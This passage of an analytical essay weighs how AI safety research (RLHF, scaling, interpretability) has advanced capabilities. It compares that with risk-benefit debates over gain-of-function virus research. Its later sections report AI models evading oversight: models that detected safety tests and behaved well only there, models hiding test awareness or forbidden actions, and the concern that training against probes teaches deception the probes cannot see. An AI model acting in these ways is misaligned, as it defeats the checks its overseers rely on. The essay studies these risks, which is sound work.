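Under P3CO, a dangerous project could go ahead if the committee thought its benefits justified the risks and no safer method would work. The 2026 policy instead bans a whole category of dangerous projects, and the main question for the board is whether a project belongs in that category. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

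A ban has some advantages. Applicants cannot get around it by exaggerating the benefits of their work, and reviewers do not have to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against the uncertain value of new knowledge. The public can also understand a ban more easily than a committee's confidential judgement. The United States Government presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

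But the standard is less clear than this suggests. A footnote to the definition of prohibited research says that some of the work will help develop vaccines and other medical protections, and that readers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. The policy also says it will not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

A project might change which animals a virus can infect so that scientists can test a vaccine on them. Changing the range of hosts is one of the seven outcomes, so if the altered virus could cause serious harm, a strict reader would reject the project however useful the vaccine might be. Another reader could follow the footnote, decide that the vaccine was worth the risk, and conclude that the project was never in the prohibited class. P3CO's reviewers would have faced the same choice, but they would have had to make it openly among themselves, using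 criteria written for that purpose.

So the policy has moved much of the weighing of risks and benefits into the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which the investigator has to apply before anyone else sees the proposal. An investigator who is convinced that a project is valuable has a reason to argue that it falls outside the definition, since admitting that it doesn't would end the discussion. The review board can correct a wrong classification only in the projects it receives or audits. The board also has to write its own criteria for judging proposals, and these will largely determine whether an unusually valuable but dangerous experiment can still be considered.

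## How much safety work has advanced capabilities so far

How much outside review AI safety research needs depends partly on how much it has already advanced capabilities. The evidence comes mainly from a few well-known cases. People mostly agree about what happened in these cases but disagree about what would have happened without the safety work.

### From RLHF to ChatGPT

When Christiano started his first RLHF project at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using feedback generated by a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. People watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games and chose the better one, and the AI system learned from their choices. The project went surprisingly well, but an attempt that year at a version for language models did not look promising.

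Geoffrey Irving wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, and he set up a larger team in 2018. The team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and its next paper made the method look ready for commercial use. Some members then began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products. That work led to InstructGPT, the models that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year.

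People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The computing power needed to run a model rises roughly in proportion to its size, so a company could give customers answers they liked better with about 1% of the computing power. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from the time, recommended the work even to people interested only in capabilities. But the comparison measured only which answers people preferred, and part of the small model's advantage came from training it to imitate answers written by contractors before RLHF began.

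### ChatGPT without RLHF

In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano wrote that the method was not yet very important to AI companies' profits. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and that most of its success came from RLHF. He also pointed to the race ChatGPT had started between Google and Microsoft. Much later, Christiano added a footnote to his post, "wildly" guessing that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

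These figures measure different things, since Christiano was estimating the effect of one person's work and Habryka the effect of one product. When they compared assumptions, their views were closer than they had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally, so $10 billion increased it by 2% to 5%. Christiano had been thinking of a narrower total and said he could probably accept that figure. He guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment, and that ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

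Neither man disputed that ChatGPT was hugely popular or that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. They disagreed about what OpenAI could have released without RLHF. Christiano thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused much the same excitement, because ChatGPT was easy to use, its underlying model was much better than the original GPT-3, and most people had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

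Habryka thought imitation would have been a poor substitute for RLHF, because good example conversations are hard to produce in large numbers and RLHF gives developers finer control over what a chatbot refuses to say. That control mattered because offensive remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He also pointed out that no lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF for itself. Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. This did not convince Habryka, because Schulman also cared about safety.

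A partial test came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka saw this as evidence that training by imitation alone did not produce a chatbot a company could sell. Others replied that Microsoft had trained the chatbot unusually badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The chatbot could also search the web, so users could plant pages to provoke it.

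The Bing episode is weak evidence for Habryka's view, but it suggests that RLHF mattered most for how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to embarrass its owner. Large companies care a great deal about this. Christiano had relied on comparisons in which RLHF improved ordinary answers only modestly, and those comparisons could not show how a model would behave under that pressure.

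Habryka also thought some defenders of RLHF had argued inconsistently. They had earlier told him that the work was valuable because it might not otherwise happen, and also that it would not remove an important obstacle to selling AI. If other people would soon have developed RLHF, safety researchers gained little by developing it first. Christiano answered that RLHF was always going to happen, but that doing it before it mattered commercially let safety researchers start on the next problem sooner. That position is consistent, but it implies that both the benefit and the harm were temporary.

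### The origins of scaling

Christiano thought the role of OpenAI's safety researchers in training large language models was a better argument against them than their work on RLHF.

Scaling research studies how models improve when developers give them more parameters, data and computing power. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, who had led the work at OpenAI, said that the whole reason for scaling up was that existing models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Chris Olah, another founder, said that the work was also part of the safety team Amodei had started, because the team thought forecasting AI trends would help get both the team and the problem of safety taken seriously, and Amodei agreed.

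The forecasts also helped people building AI. Researchers found that language models improved predictably with size, so a company could estimate what it would gain from a much larger model before paying for it. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and other companies later built much larger models. One forum writer suggested that this might be the most dramatic case of a forecast changing the thing it predicted, and worried that safety researchers who design tests of AI abilities might be having a similar effect now.

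The founders' account calls for some caution because they gave it after starting a company that sells large language models, and so had a reason to remember their motives as being about safety. Other people at OpenAI may have wanted larger models for different reasons. But the forum writer had heard much the same from an OpenAI employee, and Christiano's history fits the account, since his first attempt to use RLHF on a language model failed in 2017 and Irving's team succeeded two years later.

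It is harder to say what would have happened otherwise. Somebody would eventually have built a very large transformer, the design behind GPT-3, because Google researchers had invented it in 2017 and computer chips were improving. But Google at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively, so OpenAI probably brought the date forward by more than it would have if more companies had been competing. If it did so by even one year, that would be far larger than any effect Christiano or Habryka attributed to ChatGPT.

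The total effect of safety work on capabilities therefore depends heavily on whether scaling counts as safety work. If safety work is defined by intention, at least some scaling work counts, which means safety researchers contributed to one of the most important advances in the history of AI. Counting only research on how to make a given model safer excludes scaling and gives a much smaller total. Both definitions are reasonable, so critics and defenders of safety research can easily disagree without noticing that they define it differently. For a researcher choosing a project today, the history of scaling is a reason to be wary of the argument that safety research needs a more capable model to work on.

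### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

Interpretability's best-documented contribution to capabilities began with a March 2022 Anthropic paper. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the paper explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is given without further training.

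Transformers contain many attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the word the model is currently processing. Suppose a story mentions "Dr Okafor" and, a page later, the model reaches "Dr" again. An attention head in an early layer has already recorded, at "Okafor", that the previous word was "Dr". In a later layer, another type of attention head, called an induction head, uses that record to locate "Okafor" and make it a more likely next word. This works even if the name never appeared in the model's training data.

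The researchers wanted to understand how transformers work, but the finding also gave other people a clear description of something a rival design would have to do. In December 2022 a different team published Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, a language model design that replaces most or all of the attention heads with state space models, which process a text in order and keep a running summary of it. Attention compares every word with every other, so a text ten times as long takes 100 times as much work. With H3 the work grows in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the length of the text, so going from 1,000 words to 10,000 takes only about 13 times as much.

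Earlier state space models were bad at looking things up. One test, associative recall, gives a model a list of pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3", followed by "a", and the correct answer is "2". Induction heads do almost exactly this. The H3 paper sketched how a small attention model could solve the task and credited Anthropic's description of induction heads as the inspiration. A second design, Hyena, built on H3, and its paper thanked interpretability researchers, saying it "would not have been possible" without their work.

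*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, because designs of this type seemed unlikely to become the best available. That forecast now looks a little too confident, since several companies have released models that mix state space layers with attention. But H3 continued an existing line of research, and its name refers to the earlier HiPPO papers. The researchers would probably have noticed without Anthropic's help that their models were bad at recall, although they might have taken longer to see why.

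Commenters on the case study disagreed about what to conclude from it. One said that earlier capability papers had also credited interpretability, but that none of the improvements had lasted once models became larger. Attempts to build clever structure into neural networks usually lose to simpler designs with more computing power. The commenter warned against taking too much comfort from this, because one lasting improvement could have a very large effect.

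Another commenter objected to this defence because interpretability had led to just as few lasting improvements in alignment. By their count, far more papers had used interpretability to pursue capabilities than alignment. The commenter argued that Anthropic had studied transformers in general, and that most of the easy discoveries from such research would help capabilities, which are easier to improve than alignment. They wanted researchers to focus on what models value and how to change it.

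A third person objected that capabilities might be easier because there are many ways to improve them, in which case one more adds little. If there are hardly any ways to solve alignment, a single workable one could be very valuable. A discovery equally useful to both fields could then do more for alignment, even with fewer alignment researchers to use it. This reply is good in principle, but it depends on interpretability producing such a discovery.

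*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written to persuade doubters that the field is useful, claims much more influence. Besides H3, it credits interpretability with a later design called BASED and an improvement to transformers that process images, and says the list could be very long. It also argues that every major innovation in AI comes from close analysis of how networks behave. That is true only if "interpretability" includes the informal analysis that capability researchers do on their own models. Safety researchers don't do most of that work, so the long list is weak evidence of how much safety research has advanced capabilities.

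### Training with interpretability tools

H3's designers got an idea from an interpretability paper. Goodfire, a company founded to develop interpretability, wants to use interpretability tools to control training, which would be a much more direct way to improve models.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes an approach called "intentional design". A model learns everything a training example can teach, including things nobody wanted. For example, a model trained on mathematics problems solved in the voice of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to break each training update into parts that people can recognise, such as "arithmetic" and "pirate speech", and keep only the useful ones. Deleting the pirate part does not work, because the model learns it another way, but the company has developed methods that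 it thinks avoid this problem.

The safety purpose of Goodfire's approach is to stop models from picking up bad habits that their developers did not foresee. Goodfire also intends the approach to improve capabilities, and expects it to teach models more from fewer examples and get much more out of the same computing power.

The first large demonstration was about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 answer questions that call for long factual answers. A larger AI model with web search marked which claims were true. The researchers used these labels to train probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate how likely a claim is to be false.

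When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes then scored the response, and their scores were used to train Gemma, as a reward model's scores are in RLHF. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Ten percentage points of this reduction came from Gemma itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which led to fewer false claims later in the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Someone who downloaded the trained model without the probes would therefore get only the 10% reduction.

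Gemma's scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed. The largest change was a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model also made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not simply learned to say less. By the test Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, this looks like a safety improvement with almost no capability side effect.

The cost figures suggest a larger one. The team estimated that scoring the first 300 steps of training with the larger model and web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes did it for about $3,800, roughly a ninetieth as much. Reinforcement learning has worked best on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. A cheap way to score answers that are hard to check would let companies use reinforcement learning on many other tasks, and Prasad and colleagues mention making a model's code and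 reasoning less wordy as a possible next use. Other researchers had already built similar probes, and every AI company wants fewer hallucinations, so somebody would probably have tried this soon. How much the method speeds up capabilities will depend on whether it works on larger models and harder tasks, and a single experiment on a fairly small model can't settle that.

### The worry about the detector

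Many safety researchers are more worried about what this kind of training does to interpretability. Suppose a probe catches 90 of every 100 deceptive answers, and developers train the model until the probe catches only five. The model may have become honest, or it may be deceiving people as often as before in ways the probe cannot detect. Training rewards both outcomes equally, so the developers can no longer use the probe to tell which one happened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in 2022. Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

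If they are right, a project like Goodfire's could advance capabilities and also damage a tool that safety researchers will need later. The usual way of judging such projects leaves out that damage.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the technique have this problem. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not raise its score by rearranging its own internal activity. It could still have learned to write text that fooled the frozen copy, but avoiding mistakes was apparently easier. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the final test checked Gemma's claims with web searches instead of the probes. The probes that look for false claims also still worked on the trained model. About 85% of the claims they flagged were false, although they caught only 56% of its hallucinations.

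Deception would be a harder test, because no one can look up whether a model is being honest about its goals the way they can look up a historical date. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to evade the probes with more training. Goodfire also suggests using one set of interpretability tools during training and keeping a different, more thorough set for checking the finished model. This would help if the two sets fail in different ways. But Goodfire admits that most of the successful tools so far share assumptions about how models store information. A model that learned to hide from one might therefore also hide from others.

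Byrnes thinks the warning is completely right about language models but might not apply to other kinds of AI. His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must be reading their beliefs and turning them into a reward or punishment. Yet feeling bad doesn't usually make people stop believing that the friend is suffering. Byrnes attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change in response to evidence, so the reward does not directly teach the brain to hide its beliefs.

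In a February 2026 correction to this argument, Byrnes pointed out that such a system might happen to generate a deceptive plan that does not trigger the alarm. The reward would not have created the plan, but it would make the system more likely to use it again. He still considers the idea worth studying. His argument offers little support to Goodfire, though, since language models do not separate beliefs from desires in this way, and he said he had no opinion on the company.

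*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, offers a more direct defence. Training usually finds the easiest way to raise the score, so fooling a probe only has to be harder than behaving well. The researcher is more worried about developers who retrain the probe every time the model learns to evade it, because the model may eventually become unreadable to any probe. In any case, nobody yet has a lie detector so reliable that losing it would be a disaster.

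The researcher also guesses that using these methods purely to improve capabilities would harm safety tools much less than using them to make a model safe. Training a model to write tidier code doesn't particularly reward it for hiding signs of deception, whereas training it against a deception detector does. If so, a rule that accepts only work that helps safety more than capabilities could favour the more dangerous use of the methods.

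Commenters' main objection was that labs would adopt any method that seemed to fix a commercial problem without first checking whether it had ruined their detectors. The researcher thought adding such methods to frontier labs' complicated training software would be too much trouble, but one commenter estimated that the basic version would take a few days. Given how cheap Goodfire's rewards were, inconvenience is unlikely to stop labs for long if the method improves their products.

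### More practical tools

Frontier labs have been moving towards interpretability that they can use now. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work directly on practical problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain completely how neural networks work, but in December 2026 Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

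One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning before they answer, and safety teams often look for trouble by reading that reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at working without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than a predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to find out what they were "thinking" when they did so.

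Simple tools have sometimes been enough to solve a safety problem. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in Anthropic's safety tests because it had detected that they were tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts that mentioned a test with its activity on prompts that mentioned a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activity. This made Claude less likely to identify its situation as a test, so the tests became useful again. Nanda thinks that years of work on reverse-engineering networks had contributed almost nothing to this result.

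It is unclear whether the change of direction will increase or reduce side effects on capabilities. The commenter who wanted researchers to study what models value would expect a reduction. Induction heads came from the kind of broad, curiosity-driven research on transformers that Anthropic now gives less attention, and a method for hiding from a model the signs that it is being tested would be little help in designing a faster one.

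A practical safety tool can also help a product team. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a pair of models that translate another model's internal activity into ordinary English. One model writes a description, the other tries to reconstruct the original activity from it, and training rewards them when the reconstruction is accurate. The Anthropic team used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. A product team might use the same tool to find out why a model keeps failing at accounting. The researchers also released their training code and finished versions for popular open models, so people outside Anthropic can use the tool for either purpose.

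Anthropic's new projects will probably differ in how much they advance capabilities. One is to detect dangerous intentions that a model does not express, which mainly helps safety, although a good monitor also makes an AI agent easier to sell. Another is to trace unwanted behaviour back to its causes. This seems more likely to advance capabilities, because a company wants to trace every fault in its products, including those unrelated to safety. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much either project has advanced capabilities.

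### Cases that somebody noticed

These cases are known because somebody chose to write about them, which biases the record in both directions. Academics often thank earlier researchers generously, so an acknowledgement like the one in the Hyena paper can exaggerate how much a safety result mattered. But a frontier lab that used an interpretability tool to fix a failing training run would have little reason to tell its competitors. Published cases are therefore better evidence about ideas that spread between organisations than about tools that companies use internally.

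Small samples are a further problem if a few results account for most of the effect, as Hobbhahn and Chan expected. If one interpretability result in 50 greatly advanced capabilities, a random sample of 20 would include none of these about two-thirds of the time. So the lack of a major advance from interpretability so far is reassuring about the typical project, but only weak evidence against rare exceptions.

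The two largest candidates, RLHF and scaling, also came from overlapping groups of people at one company before most of the industry was paying attention to language models. They are good evidence that safety researchers can have a large effect when they work early on something central to AI that few others are trying to improve. Far more people are looking for the same improvements in 2026, so these two cases are a poor guide to the average safety paper now. The closest cases today would be safety projects on abilities that the labs still neglect.

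## Whether benefits and hazards can be put in numbers

Christiano and Habryka each guessed how many weeks ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward. Judging whether the work behind ChatGPT was worth doing also requires estimates of how much harm each week of acceleration does and how much good the work did. Biologists have attempted this kind of calculation for their most dangerous experiments. Their answers differed by a factor of about 40 million, even though they had records of laboratory accidents to start from.

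### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the US government's new funding pause and wanted someone to calculate the risks before the work resumed. As an illustration, they considered research on bird flu viruses altered to spread between mammals, and multiplied four estimates:

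- the chance that a worker catches the virus, about 0.2% per laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year)
- the chance that this infection spreads widely, 5% to 60%
- the number of people a flu pandemic infects, 24% to 38% of seven billion
- the share of infected people who die, 1% to 60%

The first figure came from US records of work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, which showed four infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. Multiplying the first two figures gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year. Multiplying all four gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The actual number of deaths would be zero in almost every year, but the average includes a small chance of an enormous disaster.

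The paper puts the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which seems to be a mistake. Its own inputs give about 17 million (24% of seven billion, times 1%), which also fits the figure of 2,000 expected deaths. Most of the remaining range comes from the fatality rate, because nobody knew how deadly the altered virus would be in people.

Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their estimate might be too high, because most laboratories doing this work had extra safeguards and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. They also wrote that it might be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included less secure laboratories, so the true infection rate in the high-security ones was probably higher than 0.2%.

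### Once in 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Ron Fouchier, who led the bird flu research in Rotterdam, recalculated the risk from the same accident records, adjusting for his own laboratory's safeguards. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the infected worker less than once in 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, quotes the comparison that this is more than twice the age of the universe.

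Taking the higher end of both estimates, the chance per year falls from about 0.12% to three in 100 billion. These are the changes that produce the gap:

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, and counts by worker | 14 |
| Allows for better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Allows for vaccination | 3 |
| Allows for antiviral drugs after an accident | 5 |
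| Assumes that a vaccinated, treated worker sheds less virus | 100 |
| Assumes that quarantine limits the worker's contacts | 100 |
| Assumes that the altered virus spreads less easily | 2 |

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, rejected most of these changes. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, and Fouchier had treated this as a rate below one in the whole period, but the true rate could be higher. If it is *p* per laboratory-year, the chance of no viral infections in *n* laboratory-years is about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5% when *pn* is 3. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3/2,044, or about 0.15%, which is close to the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Many of those laboratories did not study viruses, so the limit is higher still.

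They called the factor of 10 for better safeguards arbitrary. They also thought Fouchier had counted the protection from vaccines and drugs twice, because many workers in the original records already had it. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, far short of 100 times.

Their objection to quarantine matters most, because quarantine helps only if somebody notices the accident. In three incidents at US government laboratories in 2014, staff had moved dangerous material out of secure rooms because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Suppose quarantine and treatment each cut the spread 100-fold when staff notice an infection, but staff miss one infection in ten. The risk then falls only about tenfold, not the 10,000-fold that multiplying the two factors would suggest, because both safeguards fail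 whenever nobody notices.

Anyone relying on an extremely low estimate also has to allow for a mistake in the calculation. If there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's method is badly wrong and the true risk is 0.01% a year, that possibility alone contributes an annual risk of one in ten million, more than 3,000 times his highest estimate.

Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year for the sake of argument. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) applies that rate to 30 laboratories over ten years. The chance of at least one infection is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did. This gives 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year, which no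 ethics board would accept in a medical trial.

In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) answered that only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work and that Klotz had not justified the 10% figure. With Fouchier's highest figure for spread, 0.003%, Klotz's calculation gives about one expected death across 30 laboratories and ten years. Whether the research looked acceptable therefore depended mainly on a probability that nobody had measured. Fouchier accepted that his factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that some bird flu viruses had no readily available vaccine, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus.

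The two sides also disagreed about whether Fouchier could lower the estimated risk without lowering the estimated benefit. He argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments were supposed to show which natural viruses threatened people. If three-quarters of the altered viruses were harmless to humans, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but health officials using the results would also respond to the wrong virus three times out of four.

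### The study the government commissioned

During the funding pause, the National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do a fuller analysis. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the contract was worth $1.1 million. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) describes the study's four parts, which covered accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits.

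Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the government's advisory board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. To estimate the risk from accidents, his team multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that a local outbreak would escape control, and the harm from a global outbreak. One model traced the equipment failures and human mistakes that could release a virus. Others simulated how the first few cases would spread and what would happen if the virus reached the rest of the world. The team ran the accident model many times with different plausible inputs to see how much the results varied.

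The team estimated how much more dangerous each altered virus would be to work with than a natural strain. It found that only an altered flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. The team did not predict whether an experiment would produce such a virus, because it thought nobody could use spread between laboratory animals to predict spread between people.

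The government had also asked for absolute risks, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that they lacked the data to provide them. Human error was the main source of risk. For example, a worker was roughly 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But the team found only one set of error rates measured in biological laboratories, so it borrowed most of its figures from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. The number of high-security laboratories in the United States was also unknown.

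A relative risk can show which of two experiments is safer, but not whether either is safe enough. Doubling a risk of one in a billion might be acceptable when doubling a risk of one in 1,000 would not be. Ritterson and Casagrande thought the lack of absolute figures had distracted from the policy debate, because nobody could settle what level of risk was acceptable. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless used the study to estimate an absolute risk. It put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in this research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, then doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to include other countries, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%.

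Deliberate acts were harder to estimate because they depend on what malicious people decide to do. Casagrande's team instead calculated how often such acts would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents, which was once every 50 to 200 years for a covert act that infected a member of the public. Because thefts and similar incidents had happened often enough in the past, the team recommended taking security as seriously as safety. A reader can use that result without knowing the exact probability of an attack.

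The study described benefits in words. The team collected every published argument for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed scientists who developed vaccines and drugs. It then asked whether another method could provide the same benefit. It judged some gain-of-function work "uniquely critical", for instance in producing enough flu vaccine, and found reasonable alternatives to other work. This followed Lipsitch and Inglesby's recommendation to compare an experiment with the best other use of the money. They had pointed out that unforeseen benefits do not favour a dangerous experiment, since the safer research done in its place could have them too. However, nobody could subtract the risks, which were measured against natural flu, from benefits described only in words.

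The advisory board did not try to quantify benefits and hazards. The government had asked it for a "conceptual approach" to evaluating proposals, according to *Overview of NSABB Working Group Draft Recommendations* (Kanabrocki, 2016). In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and that reviewers should examine those studies before an agency funded them. It defined the subset as work likely to produce a pathogen that both spreads widely and causes serious disease, similar to the combination that worried Casagrande's team. The board set no maximum probability or death toll, so reviewers still had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks.

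### A break-even formula for safety work

A similar calculation for an AI safety project needs three quantities:

- *d*, the number of days by which the project brings dangerous AI forward, compared with what would have happened without it
- *r*, the amount by which each day of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points
- *b*, the amount by which the project itself lowers that chance, compared with the best other use of the researchers' time

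The project is net positive when *b* is greater than *r* × *d*.

Suppose that a project brings dangerous AI forward by five days, and that delaying AI by a year would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, say from 20% to 18%. Each day is then worth 2/365, or about 0.0055 points, so the side effect costs about 0.027 points. The project has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than that, or by about one part in 3,650. The answer changes a great deal with the value of delay:

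| Value of a year's delay | Cost of five days | Most days a project worth 0.05 points can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | about 0.003 points | 91 |
| 2 points | about 0.027 points | 9 |
| 10 points | about 0.14 points | 1.8 |

A project that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 points passes easily in the first row, passes in the second and fails in the third. Two people who agree on everything about the project could still reach opposite verdicts if only one of them thinks time is valuable. The values of *r* in the table differ by a factor of 50, whereas Christiano's and Habryka's guesses about ChatGPT, which ranged from one to 16 weeks, differed by a factor of 16.

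We don't need to know *r* if delay helps only by giving safety researchers more time and every researcher's work is equally useful. If the field has 300 people, roughly its size in early 2023, bringing dangerous AI forward by five days loses 300 × 5/365, or about four years of one researcher's work. To break even, a project that takes one researcher a year and brings dangerous AI forward by that much must do about five times as much good as an average year of safety research, one to replace the work the researcher would otherwise have done and four to make up for the lost time.

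In a field of 3,000 people, the same project would have to do about 42 times as much good, because more people would each lose five days. This overstates the loss if the extra researchers are less productive than the first 300, and understates it if delay also gives governments time to pass useful laws.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a side effect speeds up every developer equally. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds dangerous AI first and 20% if a careless one does. A safety result that makes the careful company one percentage point more likely to come first lowers the total risk by 0.1 points, and one that helps the careless company by the same amount raises it by 0.1 points. Either change is more than three times the risk added by five days in the middle row of the table. Who uses a result may therefore matter more than how many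 days it saves, although most companies probably consider themselves careful.

Benefits and hazards also tend to rise and fall together. If Bushnaq is right, an interpretability method good enough to make AI safe would also help people design more powerful systems. The estimates of *b* and *d* therefore have to rest on the same assumption about whether the method succeeds. A researcher who assumes success when estimating *b* and failure when estimating *d* makes the mistake that Lipsitch and Inglesby accused Fouchier of making.

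Multiplying averages can also give the wrong expected harm. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, almost everything needed for dangerous AI already exists, a new idea makes it arrive ten days sooner, and a year's delay is worth 4 points. In the other, many discoveries are still missing, so the idea makes no difference to when it arrives, and delay is worth nothing. Multiplying the averages, five days and 2 points per year, gives the familiar 0.027 points. But the true expected harm is half of 10 × 4/365, or about 0.055 points, because the idea makes dangerous AI arrive sooner only in the future where delay matters.

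Rare large effects cause a different problem. If 99 projects have no side effect and one brings dangerous AI forward by 500 days, the average is five days. Applying that average to every project would stop many harmless ones, and might still allow the dangerous one if its expected benefit looked large enough. A researcher would do better to look for signs that a project is the exception. Even if 100 interpretability papers have had no large side effect, the true rate could be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as for the laboratory infections. If each such effect brought dangerous AI forward by 500 days, the average would be 15 days per paper.

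Delay can also do harm, in which case *r* is negative and a capability side effect counts as a benefit. This might happen because of the overhang argument, or because people die waiting for what a safe AI might provide. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and a year's delay lowers its probability by 2 points, each day of delay saves about 440,000 expected lives. If a year's delay lowers the probability by only 0.2 points, each day saves about 44,000.

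Someone who expects a safe, very powerful AI to prevent a third of all deaths would then support delay in the first case and oppose it in the second. That comparison counts only people alive today. Including future generations would make the case for delay much stronger, since extinction would prevent them from living.

### What the numbers can still do

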